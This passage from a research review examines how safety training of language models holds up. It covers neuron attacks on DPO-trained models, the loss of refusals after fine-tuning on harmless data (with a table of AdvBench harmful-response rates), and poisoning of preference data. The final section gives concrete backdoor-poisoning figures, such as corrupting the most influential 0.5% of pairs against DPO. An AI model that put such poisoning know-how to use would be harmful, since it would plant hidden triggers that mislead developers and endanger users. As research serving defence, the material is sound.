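Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered Gemma's score under the neuron attack only from 0.71 to 0.52, while the full method lowered it to 0.23. Disabling random neurons during training gave 0.50, so the choice of neurons mattered. This is good evidence that the DPO loss doesn't inevitably produce fragile safety, because both the fragile and the sturdier model were trained with it. The experiment doesn't show whether reward-model RLHF would have spread refusal more widely, because it included no model trained that way.

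Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% on 100 harmless XSTest questions, but the models were trained on the benchmark's other 150 harmless questions, which are very similar. The threat model excludes an attacker who fine-tunes the model to make it harmful, so the results don't show that the models would stay safe after further training.

### Further training on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when nobody intends it to. Zhang and colleagues trained three chat models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, then fine-tuned them on ordinary Alpaca instructions. They compared the dataset's own pairs with their "natural" pairs, built from the model's own safe, helpful responses. The table gives the share of harmful responses to AdvBench prompts:

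| Model | Preference pairs | After DPO | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | From the dataset | 0.1% | 75.4% |
| | Natural | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | From the dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| | Natural | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | From the dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| | Natural | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Mistral went from almost perfect safety to giving harmful answers on about three prompts in four, without any harmful training data. Natural pairs left the models 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points safer at the end than the dataset's pairs did, a small gain next to the overall loss. On Alpaca and Vicuna, the harmful share rose by more after natural pairs than after the dataset's pairs. Those models ended up safer because they had started safer, so the claim that natural pairs improve retention holds only in the sense that the final models were safer.

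One idea is that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. In one test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer every harmful prompt with the same sentence, either a refusal or something unrelated. The model learned either sentence about equally quickly, reproducing it almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even on new prompts. It could learn the refusal without learning why a particular request was harmful.

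They also measured the size of the gradient that each kind of response produced at the model's output layer at the start of training. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary sentence, but only 7.3 for natural responses that addressed the request. Natural responses need a smaller change because the model already assigns them a higher probability. Their length may also have contributed, and the researchers acknowledge that this measurement can't separate the two effects.

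With supervised fine-tuning, natural responses had a clearer advantage on some models. After further training on harmless instructions, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 60.6% of prompts if it had learned from natural responses and 79.8% if it had learned from fixed refusals. Safety also tended to last better when the training responses had lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable to the model. The correlation was 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 across all the settings together, so perplexity alone is a poor guide to how well safety lasts.

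Training models to refuse after a harmful opening worked well against prefilling but gave little protection against further training. For models with fixed refusals, it changed the final share of harmful responses from 74.8% to 76.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 86.5% to 85.2% on Mistral and from 79.8% to 82.0% on Llama. Making refusals hold after a harmful opening and making them last through further training seem to be partly separate problems.

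Zhang and colleagues used reward and cost models only to choose the natural pairs, not to train a policy with reinforcement learning. A PPO policy might lose its safety just as fast, because the Alpaca fine-tuning would train it to answer and do almost nothing to preserve its refusals.

### Corrupted preference pairs

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a DPO-trained model by corrupting the most influential 0.5% of the preference pairs, whereas PPO required about 4%. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. In the Anthropic harmlessness data they used, 0.5% is about 212 pairs.

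The figure for PPO comes from an earlier study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr. With randomly chosen pairs, an attack on either method needed about 4% to 5% of them, so DPO is weaker only against an attacker who can tell which pairs matter most. Rando and Tramèr also tried selecting pairs by the size of the reward gap, but this didn't help against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO benefits from the reward model between the labels and the policy. But they designed their own selection rule around the DPO loss and left finding an equally effective rule against PPO to future work.

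A lower beta made DPO-trained models easier to corrupt because it let them move further from the reference model. Without a trigger, attackers had to corrupt about 25% of the data even when they chose the examples well, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. The more practical attack, which uses a trigger, changes the prompts as well as the labels, so they advise developers who collect preferences from outsiders to check that nobody has altered the prompts.
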